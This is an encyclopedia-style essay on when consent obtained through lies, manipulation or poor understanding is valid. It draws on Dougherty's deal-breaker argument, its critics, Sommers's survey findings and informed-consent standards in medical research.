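# Consent given under manipulation or incomplete understanding

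## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is one person's agreement to something that another person proposes to do and needs that agreement to do. People give it to surgeons, researchers, sexual partners and friends who want to borrow the car. Much of the law and ethics of consent concerns people who say yes, or sign, after being deceived or manipulated, or without understanding what they are agreeing to. Philosophers and courts must decide whether these people gave permission at all. The question arises in medical treatment, contracts and sex, and also for procedures that nobody can yet perform, such as scanning a brain to run a copy of the mind on a computer. Answering it requires an account of what valid consent does.

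Surgery is the standard example, and the standard case is *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York. Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. After some weeks a physician found a lump, and the doctors told her that they could not tell what it was without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but said that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "a surgeon who performs an operation without his patient's consent, commits an assault". He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait.

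The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted Schloendorff, and the court took her story as true only because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her. She still lost, because she had sued the hospital and Cardozo held that any wrong was the physicians' own. Later writers on informed consent treated his opinion as a key reference point, but *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) notes that scholars have questioned this use of it, and uses newly discovered records to offer another reading. These doubts don't change the legal point. Because Schloendorff had consented only to the ether examination, Cardozo classed the wrong as trespass rather than negligence, so the surgeon's skill did not matter.

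### Waiving a right

In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty calls consent permissive when it waives a right that the consent-giver holds against some interaction, and so releases the consent-receiver from his duty not to engage in it. Millum and Bromwich base their definition of valid consent on the same idea in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They hold that a person's act is valid consent to some act φ if and only if it waives her right against φ.

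The waiver is usually narrow. As Millum and Bromwich point out, a patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not consented to anyone else putting a needle in her arm, or to the doctor hugging her. Manson's *Permissive Consent* makes the same point about property. If a woman allows one friend to take her motorbike and a different friend takes it, the second friend wrongs her.

Promising is the closest of several things that are easily confused with permissive consent, because a promise also changes what people owe each other just by someone saying so. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) says that a promise creates an obligation for the speaker, while consent creates a right for somebody else. For example, a patient who consents on Monday to an operation on Friday has not promised to turn up.

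Consenting to something also differs from wanting it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger gives the example of a host who permits a man he dislikes to come to his party while hoping that he stays at home. Bolinger also imagines a world in which desire plays the role of consent, so that surgery is permissible exactly when the patient stably and autonomously desires it. In that world, Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life. If he discovers halfway through that he never really desired it, Beth has done him a serious wrong and may owe him compensation, however sincerely he asked. Because people are often bad judges of what they want, a conscientious surgeon might well decline. Consent removes this difficulty by moving the risk to Arnold. Once he has validly consented, the operation does not violate his rights even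 if he has misjudged his own desires.

The line between consenting and acquiescing is less settled, since some theorists, including the legal scholar Peter Westen, define consent as a kind of acquiescence. But Manson observes that Westen does not claim that this state of mind by itself changes what other people may do. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, regards a mere failure to protest as too ambiguous to count as consent. Benefit is the easiest of these to distinguish from consent. A doctor who forces helpful treatment on an unwilling patient commits battery, the legal term for unauthorised touching. LSU Law explains that the intention to harm is not the key element of battery.

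### Capacity, voluntariness and information

Most writers agree that consent is valid only if the person giving it has the capacity to make the decision, makes it voluntarily, and has enough information about what she is agreeing to. They disagree about what each condition requires.

In the English case *F v West Berkshire Health Authority*, a woman lacked the mental capacity to consent to sterilisation. The House of Lords held that the operation would be lawful if the doctor considered it to be in her best interests. Permission therefore had to come from somewhere other than the patient, and even if she had said yes, she would not have waived any right. On the natural view of such a case, as Enoch (2024) puts it in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, it is as if "nothing consentish has happened".

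Manson uses two cases to illustrate voluntariness. In the first, a man asks a woman whether he may kiss her hand, and she gives him permission by nodding and holding it out. In the second, she makes the same gesture, but he has told her that he will kill her if she refuses, and she believes him, so he does not have permission. Threats clearly make consent involuntary, but influence that involves no threat is much harder to classify.

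A person can misunderstand what they are agreeing to even when no one pressures or deceives them. Millum and Bromwich imagine a doctor who asks, "May I draw your blood?" The patient does not know that drawing blood involves a needle. He thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, and he agrees. His agreement does not permit her to proceed, because they do not share an understanding of the parts of the procedure that would violate his rights without permission, namely putting a needle into his vein and taking blood out. Millum and Bromwich think that valid consent requires very little understanding beyond this. Dougherty has defended a far more demanding view, on which deception about any deal-breaker (a feature of the encounter that sets the person against agreeing to it) can make consent invalid.

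Consent that is not fully valid may still make an act less wrong. Enoch considers the possibility that boxing is so harmful that punching an opponent is wrong even when he consents. The punch would still be much less wrong than a sucker punch thrown at a stranger, because the opponent consented.

### A state of mind or a communication

Even when all three conditions hold, philosophers disagree about whether a person waives the right through something that happens in her mind or through something she says or does.

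According to Manson, Hurd holds that consent is a mental state in which the consent-giver intends the other person to perform the act. She takes autonomy to be the ability to change moral rights and duties by an exercise of will, and argues that if consent matters because it expresses autonomy, it must be that exercise of will. She accepts the consequence that a severely disabled person with no means of communicating can consent even though nobody will ever know. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) agrees that consent is a mental state but thinks it consists in waiving one's objection to the act, partly because it is puzzling how anyone could intend another person's actions. On his view, words and signatures are evidence of this waiver, and they bear on the culpability of the person who acts with or without them. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains the position as holding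 that speaking up only informs the consent-receiver of a change that has already occurred.

The opposing camp thinks that a purely private act cannot change what another person is permitted to do. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes as representing a strong version of this view, holds that consent requires a communicative act. Others require both the attitude and its expression. Dougherty holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reply to him in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They grant that a promise does not exist until somebody communicates it, but deny that consent works the same way.

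Defenders of the mental account often compare consent to abandoning property. If a traveller leaves her bag at the airport and decides to give it up rather than go back for it, someone who then takes it does not wrong her, even though she has told no one of her decision. Manson finds the analogy weak because abandonment gives up a right in general, whereas consent permits a particular person to do a particular thing. Dougherty goes further and denies that someone can abandon property without any behaviour.

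The disagreement matters in practice when a person says yes but means something else. In Manson's example, a woman has bought a motorbike she believes is broken. When her boss asks to ride it, she wants to please him or her, so she says "Sure, no problem" and plans to look surprised when it won't start. She would have refused if she thought it worked. The bike starts, and the boss rides off. If consent is a mental waiver, she never gave it, and the boss has taken the bike without permission, though blamelessly. Manson thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong because she freely and knowingly led the boss to believe that she was giving permission, and so has no complaint.

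A defender of the mental account can answer that she did consent, on the condition that the bike worked, and lost a gamble. Manson replies that if she had disabled the bike herself, it would be very odd to say she thought the boss was allowed to ride it if it ran. He adds that someone who places an insincere bet still has to pay up when it loses.

Cases like this have not settled the matter, because philosophers report opposite intuitions about them, sometimes about the same case. Bolinger's argument depends less on intuition. She argues that one function of consent is to make it morally safe for other people to do what the consent-giver wants done. If some inner state were necessary, Arnold could sign every consent form and Beth still could not be sure that he had consented. So communication must be enough, within limits. The behaviour must be something that everybody in the community can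 be expected to recognise as a sign of consent, and that people can avoid without undue difficulty. A man who tells his flatmate to feel free to borrow the car, and where to find the key, cannot complain afterwards that he was not really thinking. But the consent-receiver may not rely on the words if his own evidence suggests that the speaker did not mean them, and he must look for a clearer sign if a mistake would seriously harm the speaker. Bolinger admits that her view conflicts with the natural thought that people give up their rights only when they intend to.

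Her argument is persuasive about the careless or insincere yes. It does not cover people who are deceived or frightened into consenting, because they usually mean what they say, and the problem is how they came to mean it. On these cases the two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. Hurd says that the mental state she describes may result from youth, insanity or duress and so lack moral force, and Bolinger sets missing information and coercion aside as separate defects. Both therefore need the three conditions. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) suggests why the debate has lasted. Theorists on all sides admit that the ordinary word "consent" has too many senses to settle it, and the paper argues that appeals to consent's moral role face a similar problem.

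### Four separate questions

When people say that something was wrong with a person's consent, they may be making any of four claims: that the consent was invalid, that whoever received it acted wrongly in obtaining it, that the recipient is to blame, or that the outcome was bad.

Bolinger describes a case in which a doctor reasonably but wrongly believes that a patient has consented. A nurse hands the doctor a consent form bearing the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. Suppose, to extend the case, that the doctor operates and cures the patient. The outcome is good, the doctor did nothing improper in seeking consent, and nobody could reasonably blame her for going ahead. But there was no valid consent, and Bolinger concludes that the operation wronged the patient and that the doctor owes her compensation.

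Suppose a surgeon falsely boasts to his patient that he once rowed for his university. The patient has no interest in rowing, understands the operation perfectly well and would have agreed to it anyway. The operation then fails. On almost any account her consent was valid, even though he did wrong by lying to her while seeking it, he is to blame for the lie, and the outcome was bad. Dougherty makes the general point in *Deception and Consent* that whether a deception is objectionable in itself is a separate matter from whether it leaves the deceiver without valid consent.

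Someone who has consent can also be blameworthy. Hurd notes that a defendant with no good reason to believe that the other person consents may be culpable even if she does consent; the criminal law typically treats culpability without wrongdoing as at most an attempt. The wrongdoer may also be a third party. In one of Enoch's cases, a thug threatens to beat a man up, and the man hires a bodyguard. He agrees to the fee because of the threat, but he plainly owes it. In another, the thug orders the man to pay a bystander who knows nothing of the threat. Enoch is less sure whether that payment is valid, and he insists that the bystander's innocence does not settle the question.

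Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer 2011) challenges the usual assumption that consent to clinical research is valid when it represents the subject's autonomous authorisation. As Bolinger summarises the model, the consent-receiver may proceed if he has treated the other person fairly and responds reasonably to what he reasonably believes to be an expression of consent. The doctor with the mistaken form would then seem to have permission after all. Bolinger objects that this disconnects permission from consent, because a person could receive a consent-based permission when nobody had consented.

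Millum and Bromwich describe a case in which the choice between these approaches matters. A patient, Vincent, agrees to a muscle biopsy while picturing an ordinary syringe. The needle is far larger, and he would have refused had he known. The consent form described the needle accurately, and the doctor had offered to show him the equipment. They find it plausible that she did nothing wrong by going ahead, but they still treat the validity of his consent as a hard case that needs its own argument.

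## Lies and hidden facts

Ana Margarita Martinez, who lived in Florida, married Juan Pablo Roque believing he was a Cuban dissident like herself. One day he left their home, and a few days later he revealed on television in Havana that he was a spy sent to infiltrate dissident groups in the United States. Martinez sued the Cuban government. As Dougherty recounts, part of her case was that Roque's fraud meant she had never validly consented to sex with him. Her lawyer said she would have refused had she known. Martinez won millions of dollars in damages, but Cuba did not contest the suit, so her victory does not show that the argument was sound.

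The lawyer's reasoning applies to far more than spies. People lie to prospective partners about their age, their income and what they want from a relationship, and sometimes the partner would have refused if they had known the truth. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) argues that the deceived person has not validly consented in any of these cases.

### Dougherty's argument

Dougherty rejects what he calls the Lenient Thesis, the view that misleading someone into sex is only a minor wrong when the deception is about matters such as one's natural hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. He argues that having sex with someone who has not validly consented is seriously wrong, and that someone deceived into sex has not validly consented. He concludes that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong.

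Here, "deceiving into sex" means using deception to hide a deal-breaker about the encounter, which includes the other person. A lie that makes no difference to the decision, like the surgeon's boast about rowing, does not count.

Some philosophers would reject the premise that sex without consent is always seriously wrong. Alan Wertheimer, for example, thinks the seriousness of the wrong depends largely on the harm the victim can expect to suffer. Dougherty replies with the case of a man who has sex with a comatose patient and makes sure she is not injured and never finds out. His act is still seriously wrong, and Dougherty thinks only the lack of consent can explain why.

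Most of the dispute concerns the other premise. Everyone agrees that a woman does not validly consent to sex with a man who is impersonating her husband. Anyone who thinks that a lie about a man's job is different needs to explain why. The usual answer is that identity is a core feature of the encounter and a job is a peripheral one, much as criminal law separates fraud about the nature of an act from fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. But people who accept this distinction disagree about cases such as Martinez's, or that of a British undercover policeman who began a relationship with an environmentalist to infiltrate her group. Dougherty thinks they disagree because they have different views about how much a partner's politics should matter. He objects to imposing any such view on the person whose consent is at issue. If she decides for herself what matters, then the core features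 are her deal-breakers, meaning the features that would change her decision.

Dougherty also argues from a case that has nothing to do with sex. Aisha asks a man to let her dog into his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he comes home to find a Chihuahua. His agreement to admit her dog is no defence. If he had said "any dog except a Chihuahua", she would plainly have been trespassing, and Dougherty thinks it makes no difference whether he says this aloud when she already knows it. Even if she only suspects that he might object, and lies in case he does, she still can't claim his permission. Dougherty sees no relevant difference between Aisha and Chloe, a soldier who tells a peace-loving hippie that she was in a war zone as a humanitarian, because the hippie will not sleep with soldiers.

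These two arguments are meant to show that deception about a deal-breaker defeats consent. To explain why it does, Dougherty offers a third:

1. The rights that a person waives are the rights that she intends to waive. Dougherty calls this the Intentions Thesis. Rights mark out areas of life in which a person's own choices settle what others may do, and she would not be fully in charge of those areas if she could waive a right without intending to.
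2. Intentions have limits that people do not spell out. Someone who intends to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if the thought of rabies has never crossed her mind.
3. A deal-breaker lies outside these limits, because the person is unwilling to go ahead with anything that has that feature.
4. So if the encounter has a deal-breaker, she has not consented to it.

None of these steps mentions lying. The conclusion applies equally to a person who is simply mistaken.

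### The film star and the skis

Hurd uses an example to show how much consent depends on what the person intended. Alice sleeps with a man she mistakenly thinks is Robert Redford. Hurd says Alice consented if she intended to sleep with "that man", whoever he was, but not if she intended to sleep with the film star. Hurd calls the first intention *de re* (about the thing itself) and the second *de dicto* (held under a description), and she thinks most intentions are *de dicto*.

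Dougherty agrees that the exact content of Alice's intention matters, but he thinks Hurd has misapplied the terms *de re* and *de dicto*. Both of the intentions Hurd describes are *de dicto* in the standard sense, since each captures how Alice thinks of the man, Brian. To report her intention *de re* is to say only that there is a real person, Brian, with whom she intends to have sex. That is true whatever she believes about him, because he is standing in front of her. It would be true in every case of impersonation, so it cannot be enough for valid consent. It is also not enough that some description in Alice's mind fits Brian, because "the man in front of me" would fit any impersonator. A theory of consent has to specify which of her descriptions must be true of him for her consent to be valid.

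Dougherty's 2013 view makes the answer depend on Alice's deal-breakers, while Hallie Liberto's makes it depend on which rights Alice has. As Dougherty reports it, Liberto holds that a person has a right not to have sex with Smith, which she may waive for any reason, but no separate right not to have sex with Smith-with-a-headache. Liberto's *Intention and Sexual Consent* (2017) suggests that people may have intentions about their sexual experiences that do not correspond to the rights they hold. That would undermine the Intentions Thesis, because a person cannot waive part of an indivisible right. It would also seem to distinguish Alice's case from Martinez's, since Alice never waived her right against Brian, whereas Martinez did waive hers against Roque, the man she had married.

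The case Dougherty finds most troubling involves no lie. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Josef Stalin. If Courtney had known, she would have refused. Dougherty accepts that, on his account, Courtney has not validly consented. He thinks this sounds wrong only because Candace is clearly innocent, and he says she is innocent because her ignorance fully excuses her.

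To support this explanation, Dougherty changes the case so that Candace knows about Stalin and knows that Courtney would object. Now Candace seems to lack Courtney's consent. But he argues that Courtney's consent depends on her own attitudes or words, which are the same in both versions. So if Courtney does not consent when Candace knows, she does not consent when Candace is ignorant either. He allows that property law might let Candace leave the skis where they are for a while, since she relied on the agreement in good faith. He makes no similar allowance for bodies, and holds that anyone who discovers that the other person has not validly consented must stop.

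The argument works only if nothing the consent-receiver knows or does can affect whether the consent is valid. Some of Dougherty's critics reject that assumption.

### Consent and control

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree with Dougherty that a lie about a deal-breaker defeats consent, even when the subject seems trivial. But they disagree with his explanation because they think its consequences are too implausible to believe.

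If ignorance of a deal-breaker invalidates consent, people have a duty to search for deal-breakers. Anyone relying on a person's consent has to check it when there is a substantial chance that something invalidates it. For example, if a patient seems confused after a head injury, his doctor must check that he has the capacity to decide before she relies on his consent to a risky treatment, even if this means delay and an expensive psychiatric evaluation. Suppose Owen and Riya are about to have sex after a good first date. There is probably some fact about one of them that would put the other off, such as how they voted, what they watch on television or whether they washed their hands. On this view, Owen and Riya ought to question each other for at least an hour, or not have sex. Dougherty partly answers this in a footnote, saying that a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces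 may have to mention this himself. But that covers only unusual preferences, and many deal-breakers are ordinary.

The other consequence is that consent can turn out to be invalid when someone later regrets it. Dougherty writes that for consent to be valid, the person would "have to still be happy to go along with it" if she were aware of any of the event's features. Bromwich and Millum imagine that Owen has sex with Riya intending to create a deep spiritual bond, but afterwards finds that it was merely carnal. He would have refused had he known. By this standard, his consent is invalid and Riya has wronged him. In another version, Owen is married and tells Riya so. She disapproves of adultery but sleeps with him anyway, and then feels so guilty that she wishes she had refused. Her consent also seems to be invalid, although she knew he was married when she gave it.

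In his later handbook chapter, Dougherty says that asking what a person would have decided if she had known is only a rough guide, and that whether something is a deal-breaker depends on what was actually in her mind at the time. This helps with the case of Riya, who knew that Owen was married and intended to sleep with him regardless, but not with that of Owen, whose hope for a spiritual bond was part of what he intended from the start.

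Bromwich and Millum add a puzzle suggested by an anonymous referee. Riya might refuse Owen if she knew that he watches *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, but agree if she also knew that he always stands up to bullies. Since she would consent if she knew neither fact and also if she knew everything, it is hard to see why her consent should fail because she would refuse if she knew only the first.

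In their own explanation, Bromwich and Millum separate the disclosure requirement from the understanding requirement. They think deception affects consent through what the consent-receiver tells the consent-giver, whereas Dougherty explains its effect by what the consent-giver needs to understand. Suppose Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could get it by threatening to post intimate pictures of him online. Instead, knowing that he worries about refugees, she says she is collecting for refugee children, and keeps the money. Bromwich and Millum hold that she controls his decision just as surely as if she had threatened him. She has no right to give him false information, he would have refused if he had known she would keep the money, and she has good reason to think so. They conclude that his agreement is not voluntary.

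On this account, Courtney's consent in the skis case is valid, because Candace knows no more about the skis than Courtney does and so cannot control her decision by hiding anything. Owen and Riya do not have to interrogate each other. Later regret does not affect whether consent is valid, because nobody can control a decision after it has been made. Roque, however, was posing as a dissident to a woman who cared about dissident politics. If her lawyer was right about what she would have done, Roque controlled her decision in the way that Yadira controlled Dashawn's. So Dougherty's conclusion about lies can be true even if the Intentions Thesis is false.

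### Do all deal-breakers count equally?

Manson (2017), in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex*, defends a more lenient position. He measures the strength of a deal-breaker by how different the world would have to be for the deceived person to know the truth and still agree. He imagines a woman who would prefer not to sleep with older men, and a man who dyes his hair to look younger. She finds him witty and attractive, and if she had known his age, she might as easily have changed her mind about older men as refused. His age is therefore a weak deal-breaker. The deal-breaker is strong when a man lies about his faith to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion.

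Manson describes a theory on which voluntariness is a matter of degree and only lies about strong deal-breakers make consent invalid. This would explain why people tend to be lenient towards lies about hair colour, which few of them feel strongly about. Manson doesn't say how strong a deal-breaker has to be, and he points out that theories of coercion have the same gap. He claims to have shown only that Dougherty has not refuted the theory, not that it is true.

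Bromwich and Millum reply that a deceived woman should not feel any better on learning that she would not have minded if her life had gone slightly differently, because her lover deceived her in the life she actually has. They accept that threats come in degrees, since a person can reasonably resist a weak threat but not a threat to her life. But the degree depends on what this particular person can resist in her actual situation, and a successful lie gives her nothing to resist. Their reply seems right on this point.

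Manson has another argument, which does not depend on degrees. Suppose a woman puts a sign in her yard offering free clothes to the homeless. If a man with a home takes them, he wrongs her, because she gave permission only to a type of person. Now suppose she often sees a badly dressed man called Bob wandering the streets at night. She assumes he is homeless, so she leaves out a parcel of clothes and writes him a note offering them to him. Bob is a well-paid professor. He doesn't know why anyone is giving him clothes, but he understands the note and takes them. Manson says that Bob does not wrong her, because she gave permission to him, and her false assumption was only her reason for giving it.

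He thinks sexual consent is usually like the note. A patient who agrees to surgery without naming a surgeon permits any qualified surgeon to operate. But a woman who agrees to sleep with a man because she thinks he went to Harvard has not given permission to every other Harvard graduate. The distinction deals well with innocent mistakes but is less helpful with lies. If Bob had dressed in rags to get the parcel, the note would still have named him, but it would be much harder to believe that he was free to take the clothes.

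Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer another way to separate serious deceptions from white lies. They say that the deceived person gives valid consent, but not to the act that takes place. Semantic conventions help to settle what an agreement covers. A man who secretly removes a condom is doing something his partner never agreed to, while a man who tells a white lie is not. The paper describes four cases, Identity, Condom, Interest and Taste, and stipulates that in each the victim would have refused had they known the truth. It notes that many people would nevertheless call only the first two sexual assault. A convention can explain this pattern without relying on how strongly each victim felt. But Dougherty could ask why a convention should settle the matter for someone who, unlike most people, cares about a partner's tastes.

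In *Consent and Deception*, Jubb (2017) worries about how far Dougherty's argument generalises, because deception helps to smooth social life. He argues that deceit seems to leave consent intact in a range of cases outside sex, and that similar explanations can be given for sexual deceit. He also proposes a way to explain why some sexual deceptions are seriously wrong without relying on a lack of consent or on harm. If this works, someone can condemn these deceptions without accepting that lies about deal-breakers always defeat consent. Jubb does not fully defend the lenient view, which he thinks is probably wrong about at least some sexual deception.

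These critics think Dougherty's test catches too many lies, but Matey argues in *Sexual Consent and Lying About One's Self* that it misses some. She agrees that a lie about a deal-breaker is enough to interfere with consent, but thinks other lies can too. She cites empirical findings that most people see moral character as the most important part of who their partner is. A man who lies about his character therefore gives his partner a false idea of the person she is consenting to, even if she would have slept with him anyway. This conflicts with Dougherty's explicit view that a lie does not affect consent if the truth would not have changed the decision.

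### Duties and awareness

Dougherty sorts theories of deception and consent into two groups. Duty-first theories begin with the consent-receiver's duties, such as the duty not to tell certain lies, and hold that he lacks valid consent if he has broken one of them. Awareness-first theories begin with what the consent-giver must be aware of, and may then derive what the consent-receiver must tell her. The Intentions Thesis leads to an awareness-first theory, while Bromwich and Millum's account of control fits better in the duty-first group. Dougherty does not think anyone has to choose between the approaches, since deception might invalidate consent in more than one way.

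Duty-first and awareness-first theories differ most sharply over innocent mistakes. On a duty-first theory, Courtney's consent to the skis is valid because Candace has done nothing wrong. On an awareness-first theory, if Courtney needed to know about Stalin, her consent fails whether Candace lied, kept quiet or had no idea. Dougherty admits that many people will find this counterintuitive. An awareness-first theorist can reply that the source of the mistake still affects how much blame Candace deserves, and can also avoid the result by not requiring a person to know about every deal-breaker.

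Silence is harder to classify than lying. Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which includes misleading omissions but not leaving someone's existing mistake uncorrected. Suppose Roque had never claimed to be a dissident and Martinez had just assumed it. A duty-first theorist would ask whether a husband owes his wife this information, while an awareness-first theorist would ask only whether she needed it to give valid consent. Context can also make silence deceptive, as in Bromwich and Millum's example of a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one, leading the patient to assume the list is complete.

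Defenders of a duty-first theory have to say which lies make consent invalid, even though lies look like the easy case for their theory. In business, people often mislead each other without making the deal invalid. A woman who wants to lease a car may pretend to be less interested than she is, and the owner may mislead her about the lowest price the owner would accept. But she may not pay with counterfeit money, and the owner may not lie about critical features of the car. In medicine, the law and professional codes settle much of the question, because a doctor who must disclose a risk must also not lie about it.

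There is no such code for sex. One proposal, which Dougherty attributes to Lazenby and Gabriel's *Permissible Secrets*, uses duties of disclosure in the same way. A deceiver lacks valid consent if and only if the deception breaks a duty to disclose. Someone might have to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted infection, but not about having been the victim of a sex crime. A lie to protect that secret would then leave the partner's consent valid, even if the truth would have been a deal-breaker. A person might also have to reveal some facts only when asked. The proposal protects privacy, which the deal-breaker test does not, but it depends on an independent account of what sexual partners owe each other.

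The legal scholar Joan McGregor distinguishes between deceptions by whether people expect them. People often lie about their income, so discovering such a lie is less shocking than discovering an impostor. Dougherty objects that even if impersonating husbands became common enough for people to expect it, the victims would still not be consenting.

### What ordinary people think

Many of these arguments depend on intuitions about cases, and other people may not share them. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) surveyed adults in the United States through two online services, only one of which supplied nationally representative samples. Participants read short stories in which one person lies about something he knows is a deal-breaker for the other.

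In one story, Ellen says clearly that she will not sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her that he is not, and she agrees to sleep with him. One hundred people rated whether Ellen had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average was 77. About a third gave the maximum rating, 12 per cent gave a rating below the midpoint, and four people chose 0. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. When Sommers swapped the sexes in a separate study, she found no significant difference. Lazenby and Gabriel, whom she quotes, include being in a relationship among the things that people expect a partner to disclose, so even their more lenient theory would probably contradict the majority's view.

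Sommers found a similar pattern in other settings:

| What the lie concealed | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A sexual partner's bisexuality | 50 | 90 |
| A sexual partner's criminal record | 54 | 62 |
| A sexual partner's HIV, which he passes on | 52 | 49 |
| That insurance would not cover an operation | 97 | 67 |
| What police officers were searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
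| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |

Respondents disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the surgery story, Marvin would refuse an elective ankle operation if he had to pay for it himself, and his doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. Two thirds of respondents rated his consent above the midpoint, and 35 per cent gave the maximum, but others rated it very low. In the HIV story, where Sommers was looking for a lower limit, only about half saw the sex as non-consensual, and 60 per cent said it was not rape. Some respondents who thought the man deserved punishment explained that lying about HIV was a separate offence.

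In further studies, Sommers compared lies with threats and incapacity, and she reports that respondents largely agreed that threats and incapacity invalidate consent. She concludes that they think a deceived person has waived her rights, and are not just using "consent" loosely to mean saying yes. She also found that respondents saw lies about the nature of an activity as less compatible with consent than lies about something tangential to it. Explaining this difference without circularity requires a way to identify the essence of an activity that does not rely on judgements about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two linguistic tests of how people think about actions. The "by" test predicted their judgements about consent, but the "basically doing" test did not.

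Sommers notes that surveys show what people think, which is not necessarily what is right. Dougherty expected most people to disagree with him. He argued that intuitions about sex are unreliable because moralistic attitudes have distorted them, and that we should test them against cases that don't involve sex. The surveys weaken that argument somewhat, because respondents were just as lenient about surgery and police searches, where attitudes to sex can hardly be responsible. But they don't refute it, because none of the stories in the table resembles Dougherty's example of a man who agrees to have his hair dyed brown and gets pink dye. That lie concerns the procedure itself, so Sommers's findings suggest that people might judge it more severely.

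Public opinion also has practical effects, whatever its authority in philosophy. When jurors at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent, the judge told them they would have to decide what it meant to them. Sommers also points out that deceived people may not complain, because they wrongly believe they gave up their rights by saying yes.

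## How much a person must understand

Consent can also go wrong when everybody is honest. Suppose Nora, a professional singer, agrees to have part of her thyroid gland removed. The surgeon tells her that the operation leaves about one patient in a hundred permanently hoarse, and the consent form repeats the warning. When Nora signs the form, she knows where he will cut and what he will take out. But she was anxious while he was talking, and she never took in the warning about hoarseness.

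Nora's surgeon has met the disclosure requirement, which covers what the person receiving consent must tell the person giving it. It is less clear that Nora has met the understanding requirement, which covers what the person giving consent must understand. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* describes a standard view on which these requirements have the same content, so Nora's consent is invalid if she failed to understand any one of the things the surgeon had to tell her. Millum and Bromwich find this view in all the major statements of research ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires the subject of an experiment to have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of it. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 items of information for researchers to provide, plus nine more for particular contexts, and tells them to ensure that people have adequately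 understood.

On a charitable reading, the standard view does not require a person to know the exact probability of every harm. Millum and Bromwich suggest that a person might understand the risks adequately if she has a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are, but Nora lacks even a rough idea.

### What people take in

Many real patients are in Nora's position. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey by Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients in a range of trials. Twenty-nine per cent wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. In addition, 64 per cent did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

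Mistakes like these are often signs of the therapeutic misconception, in which patients confuse the aims of research with the aims of ordinary care. A treating doctor chooses what is best for the patient, but a researcher also needs data and may order scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures that do the patient no good. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich imagine Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist carefully explains that it could harm him and is unlikely to help. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him, and he replies that he is sure it is safe, because she is a doctor.

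Survey figures should be read with some caution. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* points out that researchers' results are hard to compare because they have no agreed definition of "understanding". A patient might pick the wrong answer on a questionnaire but still have a fair idea of what she has agreed to, or pick the right one without seeing how it applies to her.

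Even so, if the standard view is correct, a great deal of medical research is done without valid consent. Few experts react as though they believe this. Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand to validly consent to joining a biobank, which stores tissue samples for research. The panel agreed on a list, with at least 70 per cent support for each fact. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who did not understand them. Either these experts were too lenient or the standard view requires people to understand too much.

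### Consent as authorization

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) make the best-known case for requiring a lot of understanding, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. They do not base it on disclosure, because a physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and can give informed consent without being told anything. They think disclosure became so prominent because the law needed a workable way to assign responsibility for injuries.

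Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorizing a treatment from merely assenting to it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorized it, and many patients submit to their doctors in a similar way. Someone who authorizes an operation uses her own authority to give the surgeon permission, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. She must understand that she is doing this. On their definition, a patient gives informed consent if she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others.

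"Substantial" understanding is less than complete. As Millum and Bromwich interpret Faden and Beauchamp, the patient must understand the facts that she would consider relevant to her decision. Nora sings for a living, so the risk of hoarseness is relevant to hers, and because she missed the warning about it, she has not autonomously authorized the operation. An accountant who missed the same warning might have autonomously authorized it, if a hoarse voice would not have mattered to him.

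The hospital can still treat Nora's signature as valid. Faden and Beauchamp recognise another sense of "informed consent", in which consent is effective if it satisfies an institution's rules. Nora's consent is effective in this sense, although it is not autonomous. The reverse is also possible. They imagine Carol, aged nineteen, who donates a kidney to her twin sister after long thought and detailed discussions with the transplant team. Carol has autonomously authorized the surgery, but her consent is not effective because the legal age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one.

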